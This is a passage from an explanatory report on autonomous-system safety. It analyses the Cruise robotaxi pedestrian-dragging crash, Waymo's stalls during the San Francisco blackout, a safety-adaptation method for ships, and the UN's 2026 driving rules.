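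The proposal relies mainly on a *safety model*, which contains the limits and assumptions from the safety case, and a *self model*, which describes how each part of the system should behave. For example, if a sensor should report 20 times a second and the rate drops to 10, the agent can conclude that the sensor is faulty. It is harder to detect a sensor that reports on time but gives wrong values, as the angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air 610 did.

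In their main example, a drone has to send its flight status to the ground at least once a second:

$$\Box\,\Diamond_{\leq 1}\,\text{send}(\text{flightStatus}, \text{user}).$$

Here $\Diamond_{\leq 1}$ means "within one second". The self model defines the antenna as working if and only if the drone can both send and receive. When the antenna is damaged, a monitor determines that the drone can no longer meet the requirement and alerts the agent.

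Strictly, the definition implies only that the drone cannot do both, so the alarm may be premature. The agent first checks whether it can still send. If it cannot, it looks for another way to communicate, and if there is none, it may have to make an emergency landing.

Fisher, Collins and colleagues propose this architecture but have not built the whole system. Engineers would at first write the monitors by hand, because extracting them automatically from a long, informal safety case would be very difficult. The monitors also detect only departures from stated limits.

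### Adapting a model outside the design domain

Researchers at the University of York and their collaborators have developed SAVE, a method that is meant to let a system change its behaviour outside its operational design domain and calculate whether the new behaviour meets its safety requirements. Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* and try it on a simplified autonomous ship.

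Engineers first divide the design domain into situations. In one example, there may be no, few or many nearby vessels of each of two types, and the time to a possible collision may be short or long, which gives $3 \times 3 \times 2 = 18$ situations. Tests provide the probability of moving from each situation to every other one, or to a failure. These probabilities define a *Markov chain*, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. A model checker can use it to calculate the probability of a failure within the next 50 situations.

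At sea, the ship updates these probabilities from what it observes. If the calculated risk exceeds a limit, SAVE finds the situation whose risk exceeds it by the most and blocks every route out of that situation in the model. For the ship, this means making a crash stop when it gets into that situation. SAVE then recalculates the risk and blocks further situations if necessary.

Vázquez and colleagues tested 20 variants with randomly altered probabilities, to represent changes such as faster vessels. A fixed controller broke the safety requirements in all 20. SAVE met them in 14 by blocking at most four situations.

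The requirements were extremely loose, though. The probability of having too little time to react had to be below 0.99, and the probability of a near-catastrophic collision had to be below 0.95, in both cases over 50 situations. If the risk is the same in each situation, the collision limit allows a risk per situation of

$$1 - (1 - 0.95)^{1/50} \approx 0.058,$$

or nearly 6%. The method could use stricter limits, but the experiment does not show how often it would meet them.

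Blocking a situation also lowers the calculated risk partly by assumption. Suppose that a ship in open water has a 1% chance of failing at each step and a 10% chance of entering crowded water. In crowded water it has a 20% chance of failing, and otherwise returns to open water. A ship that starts in open water has about a 75% chance of failing within 50 steps. Blocking the crowded situation lowers this to about 9%. But in nearly all of the other 91% of cases, the ship has stopped in crowded water, where, in the model, nothing more can happen to it. A real ship takes time to stop and can still be hit afterwards. Vázquez and colleagues list implementing the crash stop as future work.

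SAVE also has to describe every new event using its existing situations. If a vessel unexpectedly slows down, the probabilities change, and SAVE can adapt if it observes enough of the change in time. But it has no situation for a tsunami or a type of vessel the engineers left out, so its calculated risk would not include them.

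## Moving after a crash: the Cruise robotaxi of October 2023

A driverless car can usually stop in an emergency, so its designers mostly have to decide where and when it should. On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and stopped with her underneath it. It then started moving again to reach a better place to stop, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

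Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), commissioned two investigations. The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told the authorities. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Koopman (2024) combined the two reports' timelines and drew lessons about safety engineering, which neither investigation covered.

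### The sequence of events

At about 9:29 pm, the robotaxi was waiting at a red light with nobody on board. A human-driven Nissan was waiting in the lane to its left. After the light turned green, a woman started to cross on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

The times below are in seconds before or after the robotaxi first touched her.

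| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps into the crossing. The robotaxi is travelling at about 5.5 mph and accelerating. |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane. Its speed is now about 13.5 mph. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking. |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi loses continuous track of her. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it. |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi, now at 19.1 mph, begins to brake and steer right. |
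| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | It stops. |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph. |
| 5.8 | A fault check triggers a stop. |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest with a rear wheel on her legs. |

The robotaxi's software chose its response to a collision based on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed. In this case it should have made an emergency stop and stayed still. However, the pedestrian was so low and so close to the bumper that the lidars, which measure distances with laser light, detected only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software recorded a side collision, for which the response was to pull over into the outermost lane. The robotaxi was already in that lane, but the edge of the lane was mislabelled on its map, so the software rejected the spot where the car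 had stopped.

The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion and made a wheel spin, so the wheels' rotations no longer matched. According to Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the software flagged this as a failed wheel-speed sensor, and the car slowed to a halt. Otherwise, it could have continued for up to 100 feet. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never identified them as a person's.

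### Could it have avoided hitting her?

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have missed the pedestrian if it had braked at the moment she landed in its lane. It braked about half a second too late to avoid her. A human driver would probably have hit her too, since Exponent allows at least 1.1 seconds to react and another 1.1 to stop.

If the robotaxi's computer had braked as soon as the Nissan hit the pedestrian, it would have had 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi reached her. Exponent's summary suggests that the robotaxi might still have hit her, which is hard to reconcile with Exponent's finding that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have been enough to avoid the collision.

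Koopman also criticises the robotaxi for accelerating while she was in front of it. The software correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time. But California law requires drivers to slow down or take other care as necessary when they approach someone in a crossing, and the extra speed left less time to react to anything unexpected. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so braking from 13.5 mph takes about 54% of the distance needed from 18.4 mph, the robotaxi's speed when she landed in its lane.

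### Functional insufficiency

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident. Koopman describes the problem as a *functional insufficiency*, a term from the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 21448. It means the system works as built but is unsafe in some situations, because its specification is incomplete or its sensors and algorithms are not capable enough. Adding a backup computer with the same software would not have helped, because it would also have pulled the car over. MCAS's specification had the same kind of weakness, although a faulty sensor triggered it.

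The robotaxi's perception system lost track of a person a few feet away and then misjudged where she was. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi's predicted paths for the pedestrian and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But the software only checked whether either of them would get in the robotaxi's way, and did not account for what might happen if they hit each other.

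The specification was also at fault, and better recognition of pedestrians might not have changed the outcome. As a sensible precaution, after a collision the software treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, even if it could not identify the object. The robotaxi was therefore already responding as though it had hit a person, but the rules still allowed it to pull over because the software had classified the impact as a side collision.

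Cruise designed the pull-over to reach a minimal risk condition away from traffic. The robotaxi had already stopped when it began to pull over. Koopman objects to the term "minimal risk condition" because the remaining risk need not be minimal. He argues that a car should not move after a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable person nearby is, including anyone underneath it.

Smart Cities Dive reports complaints about stranded Cruise cars almost from the start of the service in summer 2022, along with accusations that they interfered with emergency vehicles. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) mentions dozens of complaints from the city's emergency services and suggests that Cruise may have programmed the immediate pull-over in response. This is a guess, since the published part of Exponent's report gives no reason for the pull-over beyond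 reaching a minimal risk condition.

Even if blocking a lane is a serious nuisance, it is hard to justify moving so soon. As with MCAS and Autoland, how sure the software should be depends on the cost of each mistake. If dragging someone is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car should move only if the chance that someone is underneath is below about 1 in 10,000. It is difficult to see how the software could have been that confident within a twentieth of a second of stopping, right after running over something that it was treating as a possible pedestrian. (Waiting has costs of its own, as Waymo's robotaxis showed when they stopped and stayed put during a blackout in the same city.)

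### Who should have decided to move?

The robotaxi was also allowed to move without human approval. It automatically contacted Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona but did not wait for a response before moving. The centre's staff did not watch the cars continuously. They connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the car was already dragging the pedestrian.

Koopman thinks a brief wait for remote assistance after a collision is worth the disruption to traffic. In this crash, a remote assistant could have connected within three or four seconds, but would have needed longer to understand the scene. One assistant later reported seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and hearing the bumps, and would presumably have told the car to stay where it was.

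But asking remote assistance for permission to move might not have prevented the dragging. According to Cruise's notes from the next morning, remote assistance had classified the accident as a "minor collision", after which the car was allowed to pull over. Koopman says this classification is unexplained. Requiring permission to move would help only if the assistants had a clear view of the car's surroundings and a rule to refuse when in doubt. Koopman would have kept a safety driver in the car, who could have stopped it and called an ambulance. A bystander made the emergency call, and there is no sign that Cruise or its contractors ever made one.

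### The "insane hypothetical"

Cruise staff called tracking a pedestrian through this kind of accident "unrealistic" and the scenario an "insane hypothetical". Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, called it an "edge case". These reactions are understandable, because hardly anyone would think to test a case in which a hit-and-run driver carries a pedestrian for 1.7 seconds and then throws her in front of a robotaxi.

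Koopman replies that a developer's sense of what is reasonable cannot replace methodical hazard analysis. He also considers it quite foreseeable that a car will knock a pedestrian into the next lane. The pedestrian in this crash could also have reached that lane in a more ordinary way, by seeing the Nissan coming and running back towards the pavement. The designers could have made the robotaxi slow down whenever a collision nearby seemed likely, as a careful driver might, without having to predict her exact path.

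So whether the first impact was foreseeable depends partly on how specifically one describes it. Cruise's defence is much weaker for the dragging, in which the Nissan's driver played no part. Cruise knew that a robotaxi could hit a pedestrian, because it had already specified how the car should respond, and a person hit by a car can easily end up underneath it. Beyond that, the designers only had to imagine that the software might be wrong about where the impact was. A rule to stay still after hitting anything that might be a person would have worked without the location of the impact, much as the nuclear status trees work without a diagnosis.

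Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of this defect once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven just over five million miles, so at that rate the chance that they would already have had one was about 5% to 39%. A fleet that drove a billion miles a year would have 10 to 100 such collisions annually. As Koopman points out, people commonly measure road deaths per 100 million miles, so an event this rare can still matter a great deal.

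### The recall

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems. It updated the part that detects collisions and chooses the response, and said that with the update the robotaxi would have remained stationary on 2 October. The recall report does not explain how the new software decides when to stay still, or whether it waits for a person before moving. (The UN's 2026 driving rules also deal with when a vehicle may leave a stopped state.)

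Cruise studied past driving data and ran extensive simulations to estimate how often the problem might recur, but the only result it reported for the update was that it would have worked in the accident that prompted it. The update changed only how the cars responded after a collision, so the recall did not address all the concerns of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. NHTSA had opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, based on two crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crossings.

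### What Cruise told people

The robotaxi's cameras and logs recorded the accident well enough for Exponent to reconstruct parts of it to a hundredth of a second. A 45-second video showing the dragging was ready at 2:14 am, but the system did not notify anyone until 6:28, when it had finished processing the rest of the car's data. Cruise therefore had enough data to explain the accident by the next morning, whereas investigators of the Air France 447 crash had to wait almost two years.

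Some of Cruise's contractors had evidence of the dragging even earlier. One at the scene saw blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the robotaxi had stopped, and took photographs. Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee knew about the dragging that night. At 3:45 the next morning, the director of systems integrity worked out from the remote-assistance data that it had happened and posted this in a chat channel with 77 employees. More than 100 employees knew about it before Cruise briefed officials that day.

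Cruise planned to play the full video in these briefings, let it "speak for itself", and answer any questions. The presenter's home internet connection kept interrupting the video in meetings with the mayor's office, NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, although it was described as the "biggest issue" in notes from a preparatory meeting. Two employees recalled that someone told the DMV the car had gone to a "minimal risk condition". Quinn Emanuel points out that nobody would have learned from this that a person was trapped under the car.

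City police, fire and transport officials saw the video without interruptions that afternoon. They noticed the car had moved again, asked about it, and had Cruise replay the video several times. Reporters saw only a shorter version that left out the dragging. Cruise kept telling them the car had stopped immediately after the impact, even though its senior leaders had learned otherwise hours earlier.

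Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day, but its first two written reports to the agency also omitted the dragging, although the rules required details of what happened after the crash. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. Its investigators had not interviewed the regulators. *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (Smith, 2024) also notes that GM was a client of the firm and that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

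Luu partly defends Cruise, arguing that it was probably more open than most major technology companies would have been, and that the report judged it by the standards of safety-critical industries. Those standards seem right for a company that runs driverless cars on public roads. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

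The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, citing the car's behaviour and Cruise's failure to disclose it. Two days later, Cruise paused driverless operations everywhere. Vogt resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise offered $75,000 to California's utilities commission, which regulates paid rides, to settle a case over the missing information. But Fortune (2024) reported that the judge was leaning towards a full hearing. The pedestrian reportedly received between $8 million and $12 million.

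Koopman suggests that the lack of openness hurt Cruise far more than the accident did. By December 2024, Cruise had still not resumed its driverless service, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business that month, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition.

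## Waiting for human help: Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

Two years after the Cruise robotaxi moved without waiting for anyone's approval, Waymo's robotaxis in the same city stopped to wait for approval that was slow to come, and some blocked junctions and fire engines. The cars were following a cautious rule, but hundreds of them were doing so at once.

### 20 December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark and the streets soon gridlocked.

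Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also requested confirmation from a remote human assistant before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced this check as a precaution in its early days and that it had worked well in smaller outages. In this blackout, the requests piled up. A Waymo product director later told city officials that the cars coped at first, but that as the blackout continued into the evening, more of them requested help and some waited at junctions for an answer.

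Waymo emphasises that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, while city officials focus on the stoppages. Waymo's own data show 1,593 stoppages, each lasting at least two minutes according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The average car therefore crossed about nine dark signals and made about two long stops.

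The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, counts at least 63 Waymo cars that people had to retrieve by hand. Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. The blackout left the cars needing to be moved and also made it hard to reach the people who could have moved them.

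Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park. It did not do this earlier because its protocol was to finish trips in progress, and because the electricity company had expected power to return sooner than it did.

### How remote assistance works

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote assistants. Aurora, a driverless-truck company, answered that a truck should stay safe even if nobody responds to its request for help, for example by pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*).

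Waymo's reply to Markey describes a pool of about 70 assistants on duty at any time, half in the United States and half in the Philippines, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. When a car sends a request, the system assigns it to a free assistant with the right training, who returns to the pool afterwards. The exchange takes seconds on average. The assistants do not watch or steer the cars, and a car can reject their advice. A car may request advice even when it could confidently proceed, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question itself before anyone answers.

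One assistant for every 43 cars is enough on an ordinary day because the cars need help at different times and for unrelated reasons, such as a double-parked lorry in Phoenix or a burst pipe in Los Angeles. In a blackout, hundreds of cars need help at the same time for the same reason.

### Why a rule that is safe for one car can fail for a fleet

An invented example shows how sudden the change can be. Suppose 1,000 cars share 70 assistants, and each answer takes one minute. If each car needs an answer once every two hours of driving, about eight requests arrive per minute. The assistants can handle 70 per minute, so no car has to wait.

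Now suppose that a blackout makes each car request an answer after every five minutes of driving. Without any waiting, the fleet would send about 167 requests a minute. A queue forms and grows until so many cars are waiting in it that new requests arrive no faster than the assistants can answer them. With 70 answers a minute for 1,000 cars, each car gets one about every 14.3 minutes. It spends five of those minutes driving and one being helped, so its wait is

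$$W = \frac{1{,}000}{70} - 5 - 1 \approx 8.3 \text{ minutes.}$$

| Driving time between requests | Wait per request | Cars moving at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | None | About 990 |
| 15 minutes | Almost none | About 940 |
| 10 minutes | 3.3 minutes | 700 |
| 5 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 350 |

Cars can go from requesting help every two hours to requesting it every 15 minutes with hardly any effect on waiting times. A queue forms only when the interval drops to about 13 minutes, and then it grows quickly. An operator who watched only waiting times would get very little warning.

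A single car with an assistant to itself loses one minute in six to the same rule. A test with one car would therefore show a slow but safe taxi. A blackout that affected 100 cars would look fine too, since they would send only about 17 requests a minute. This may be why the smaller outages gave Waymo no cause for alarm. To find the problem beforehand, someone would have had to verify the fleet and its assistants as one system.

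The example also suggests that parking some of the cars would help. If the operator parked 580 of the 1,000 cars, the assistants could just keep up with the other 420, and about 350 cars would still be moving at any moment, as many as before. The 580 extra cars were therefore providing no transport and only getting in the way. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and makes fewer robotaxis available if necessary. Waymo's decision to keep its service running until late in the blackout probably did more harm than having too few assistants.

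Waymo's real queue is harder to explain than the invented one. At one minute each, 70 assistants could have confirmed all 7,000 crossings in 100 minutes, and the blackout lasted much longer. Either many requests must have arrived close together, or answers must have taken much longer than usual, or many of the assistants were busy with other cities or not trained for these requests. Waymo mentions a "concentrated spike" but has not published the number of requests or the waiting times.

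In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith offers further possible explanations, which he labels as speculation. The cars may have rejected the assistants' advice. Waymo may also have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests, which can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. He was struck by pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Someone has to free these cars in the right order, which is difficult if the software treats each request separately. Blocked cars may also send their own requests, so a backlog can generate more requests.

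### Should a stop in a traffic lane count as a minimal risk condition?

Smith has argued for four years that the industry's standard definition of a minimal risk condition should set a minimum level of safety that a stop must provide. Without that minimum, a car that stops in the middle of a junction and waits has arguably completed its fallback. Its maker could then truthfully claim that its cars always reach a minimal risk condition, even when they block an ambulance.

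His argument also affects how much autonomy a company can claim. On the industry's scale, a level 4 system performs its own fallback, whereas a level 3 system relies on a person to take over on request. Smith would call a robotaxi level 4 if it keeps moving safely while it waits for advice, or reaches a safe stop by itself. If it pauses in a live lane in a way that a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 is arguably the better label, though a company selling driverless rides would presumably resist it.

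A floor could put designers under pressure to get every stopped car out of traffic, and some cars would then move when they should stay still, as Cruise's did. Waymo told Markey that its cars are designed to pull over after a collision with or without a person's confirmation. But a floor could still allow a car that has lost its sensors to stop in a lane when every alternative is worse, and require its maker to record the stop as a failure to reach a minimal risk condition. Recording it this way seems more honest, and it would give companies a reason to make such stops rare.

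### What Waymo changed

Waymo can now message the whole fleet during a regional outage, so that the cars cross dark junctions without contacting an assistant. The company also told the city that it had adjusted its driving software, given its hotline staff more training and introduced a way to rank urgent problems. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, it promised to keep a line of communication open during large-scale events.

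The fleet-wide message should work well for another blackout like this one, because it removes most of the requests instead of adding people to answer them. It also removes a safety check. Whether this matters depends on how often assistants told a car not to cross, which Waymo has not published either. If they almost never did, the check mostly caused delay.

The message addresses a known event, though, and the next surge of requests may have a different cause. Smith points out that if the power cut had also taken down the wireless networks, the cars could not have received remote assistance. They could not have received a message about the outage either. Waymo says that a car that loses contact can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over, but an earthquake could both cut the connection and block the kerbs. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, have called for emergency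 planning that covers lost communications, overwhelmed assistants and retrieval crews, and cities that depend heavily on automated vehicles.

### The hearing and the Senate inquiry

San Francisco's supervisors questioned Waymo at a hearing on 2 March 2026. The company apologised and agreed that firefighters and police should not have to remove its cars. It declined to disclose how long the cars had obstructed traffic, when it would have more capacity, or how many assistants it had relative to its fleet, although it had given Markey the numbers of assistants and cars two weeks earlier. In January it had tried to keep even the number of stoppages secret, and a judge reprimanded it for this.

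The city has little power to impose requirements on robotaxis because the state regulates them. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted the wait of almost an hour with the 30 seconds that a new state law allows for an answer.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), published the same month by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need human help. Waymo called this rate a trade secret. It is the main number an outsider would need to work out when the queue will overflow.

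The inquiry paid a lot of attention to *latency*, the time a signal takes to travel between car and assistant. Waymo's median is 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. The extra tenth of a second made practically no difference on 20 December, when cars were waiting for minutes, though it would matter a great deal if the assistants were steering.

More worryingly, a confirmation from a person can add errors as well as catch them. The companies all assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous instructions. But the NTSB, which also investigates road accidents, found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. The car's own checks may be better at rejecting a path that leads into an obstacle than one that is illegal.

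On 31 March, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance. He accepted that it may be an important safeguard if somebody oversees it.

### Robotaxis at emergency scenes

Robotaxis also got in the way of emergency crews on days without a blackout. KTVU reported on a video of a Waymo blocking a street that emergency crews were trying to use after a mass shooting in Austin. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) describes how a deputy constable had to climb into an empty Waymo and drive it out of the way of crews heading to a fatal gas explosion.

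On 20 June 2026, a Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene that was obscured by heavy smoke and not marked off with cones. It braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped, and a remote assistant helped it reverse out. *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Zoox recalled all its vehicles because the software might fail to detect heavy smoke.

Zoox had an assistant available, and the assistant's advice worked, but the car got it only after entering the scene. More assistants would not have prevented this, because the car's software had not recognised the smoke as a reason to stop.

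Texas responded to the blocked emergency crews with rules that require licences and emergency response plans and strengthen the state's oversight of robotaxi fleets (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026). In California, local officials can now use geofences to keep robotaxis out of an emergency area. A geofence helps only if the cars stay outside it, and a deputy fire chief told the March hearing that a Waymo had encroached on a fire scene inside an area it was supposed to avoid.

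### "Not rare or extreme"

On 8 July, NHTSA (2026) wrote to all developers of driverless vehicles about a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency services. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, denied that emergency scenes are "edge cases" and called these failures a functional insufficiency, the term Koopman applied to the Cruise accident.

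He is right, at least for a large fleet. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year and passes one emergency scene in that time could fairly call it rare. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week, so at the same rate they would pass about 400 such scenes every week. Engineers can collect, simulate and test cases this frequent. A blackout across a third of a city is much rarer but still foreseeable.

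Morrison told the developers to bring their solutions to meetings by the end of July. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* reports that Waymo declined to comment on the letter, so the best public evidence of the industry's response is what its cars did afterwards. The letter set no performance standard or penalty, and NHTSA had not opened a formal investigation.

On 30 July the agency announced new work on federal guidance, covering emergency crews, remote assistance and what a car should do after a crash. In the same package it allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) also describes a bill by Representative Kevin Mullin that would turn the letter's demands into law. Companies would have to answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds and keep their cars out of a specified area within two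 minutes of a notice. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*, Congress is unlikely to pass federal standards for driverless passenger cars in the current session.

### Where things stood in late 2026

California banned Waymo from its freeways on 11 November. Three Waymo cars had driven into a closed construction zone on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police officers who were deliberately slowing traffic on Highway 280, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo then also stopped using freeways in the rest of the country.

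Later that month Waymo issued two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. One was for cars entering closed freeway lanes, which had happened eleven times between 1 October and 9 November without a collision. For now, the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. The other was for cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to. Rivers (2026) explains in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo had fixed this second problem before it filed the recall.

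The fault with hand signals would have been serious in a blackout. Police had to direct traffic at some of San Francisco's dark junctions, and a car that crosses more decisively without asking for human help must reliably notice an officer signalling it to wait. Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that such cases are hard because driving is partly social. When the lights fail or a tree blocks the road, people work out who goes first by nodding and waving.

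### Crash rates

Waymo's safety record in ordinary traffic is excellent. The company calculates that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. It told San Francisco's supervisors that the reduction in their city was 88%, and by September 2026 it claimed 95% fewer serious crashes overall. These are the company's own comparisons, but moderate errors in the method would not reverse so large a difference. Taking the cars off the road because of the blackout would probably lead to more injuries.

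Waymo's crash rates don't include ambulance delays, though, or any deaths those delays cause. They are also averages over mostly ordinary days. Robotaxis share software and human assistants, so they can all fail on the same evening, while human drivers make mistakes mostly independently. The 127 million miles may therefore include only one or two tests of how the whole fleet behaves in a citywide emergency, and the cars did badly in the largest one so far.

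## The UN driving rules of 2026: a careful human driver as the standard

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted its first rules for vehicles that do all the driving themselves. According to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026), the core requirement is that the vehicle must present no unreasonable risk and be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The UN is trying to set a standard for emergencies in advance without listing them, whereas San Francisco and NHTSA objected to how robotaxis behaved in emergencies after the cars had got in the way.

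The forum adopted parallel versions because its members work under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the EU and Japan, where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, and it will bind every member that does not opt out. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries such as the United States, China and Canada, which each decide how much of it to put into national law. The United Nations (2026) gave governments six months from 30 July to object to Regulation No. 185, so it will probably not take effect before the end of January 2027. It will fail if more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a shorter estimate of about a month for the rules to take effect.

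### How the rules deal with the unforeseen

Like the earlier EU law, the rules cover nominal, critical and failure situations. According to Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer group that commented on the draft, the vehicle's main duties are to obey traffic rules, respond to priority vehicles, avoid unreasonable disruption to traffic, prevent collisions, and manage the limits of its operational design domain (ODD).

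Some duties are worded as absolutes. Under the draft of early 2026, "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause collisions". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the American car industry, objected that no driver can guarantee this, because sensors get obscured, other people act unpredictably and braking takes distance. Whether a system meets the duty depends partly on what counts as causing a collision. The Cruise robotaxi arguably did not cause its first impact with the pedestrian, since the Nissan threw her into its path, but it did cause the dragging.

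Manufacturers have to address "reasonably foreseeable" situations in their safety case. In any other situation, the vehicle must still meet the careful-driver standard and fall back when it cannot carry on. Like the nuclear status trees, fallback does not require a diagnosis. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons why a car might have to stop itself, including combinations of events "beyond imagination". A car can respond even to those, provided it detects that something is wrong.

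The drafters have postponed much of the work on remote staff. In October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the UK proposed four categories of remote task: disabling a vehicle's automation, overseeing a fleet, giving a vehicle information, and driving it. The UK wants to agree on definitions first and might then propose requirements for what a vehicle should do when expected remote help does not come, which was the problem in the San Francisco blackout.

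Another British proposal, also on GlobalAutoRegs, covers instructions from police and other "road safety agents", such as an order to move out of the way. It would let a manufacturer rely on remote staff to carry out these instructions, or let the officer drive the vehicle. The second option would seem to allow what happened in Dallas, where a deputy constable got into an empty Waymo and drove it away.

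### From "minimal" to "mitigated" risk

The rules replace the minimal risk condition with a *mitigated risk condition*, which implies only that stopping has reduced the risk. This addresses Koopman's objection to the word "minimal", but not Smith's call for a minimum level of safety. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* explains that the performance requirements specify when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how, or what the end state should be. The drafters expect the vehicle to come to a full stop with its parking brake on, and possibly its hazard lights.

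GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes guidance proposed by SAE International, the engineering body behind the industry's standard definitions, that a vehicle leaving its operational design domain (ODD) must aim to stop in a safe location. In a paper on GlobalAutoRegs, SAE also pointed out that the regulation does not define an unsafe location, and that manufacturers need not report a stop in one. They only have to report a failure to reach the minimal risk condition at all. A robotaxi could therefore stop across the exit of a fire station without its manufacturer having to report it under this requirement.

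It is also unclear when a stopped vehicle may move again. After a collision, the draft has the vehicle "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent". This rule would have kept the Cruise robotaxi still. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation replies that in many parts of the United States such an agent may not arrive quickly. A car stopped in a fast lane at night may be in more danger if it waits, so the rule probably needs an exception, preferably one that requires authorisation from outside the car.

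For other stops, Kröger and Brettin found few details in European and American rules or in the main safety standards. EU law allows a fully automated vehicle to leave the stopped state once its self-checks, a person on board or a remote operator confirms that the cause of the stop is gone. Under German rules, a remote supervisor checks the manoeuvre the car proposes. An ISO standard always requires a person to be involved.

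A self-check gives little protection if the car has misidentified the cause. A remote operator may do better, but would have to take over suddenly after a long time with little to do, which is the problem Bainbridge described. Kröger and Brettin still consider outside help indispensable while these vehicles are new. In September the UK listed the obligations of a stopped vehicle among its open questions for the next phase of the UN rules.

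### What replaces a fixed test

A conventional vehicle regulation might require a car to stop from a given speed within a given distance. For automated driving, the drafters rely less on pass-or-fail tests of this kind, as their Japanese co-chair explained in a session report quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. They rely more on the following:

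- **A safety management system.** This is the manufacturer's organisation for finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life, and auditors inspect it.
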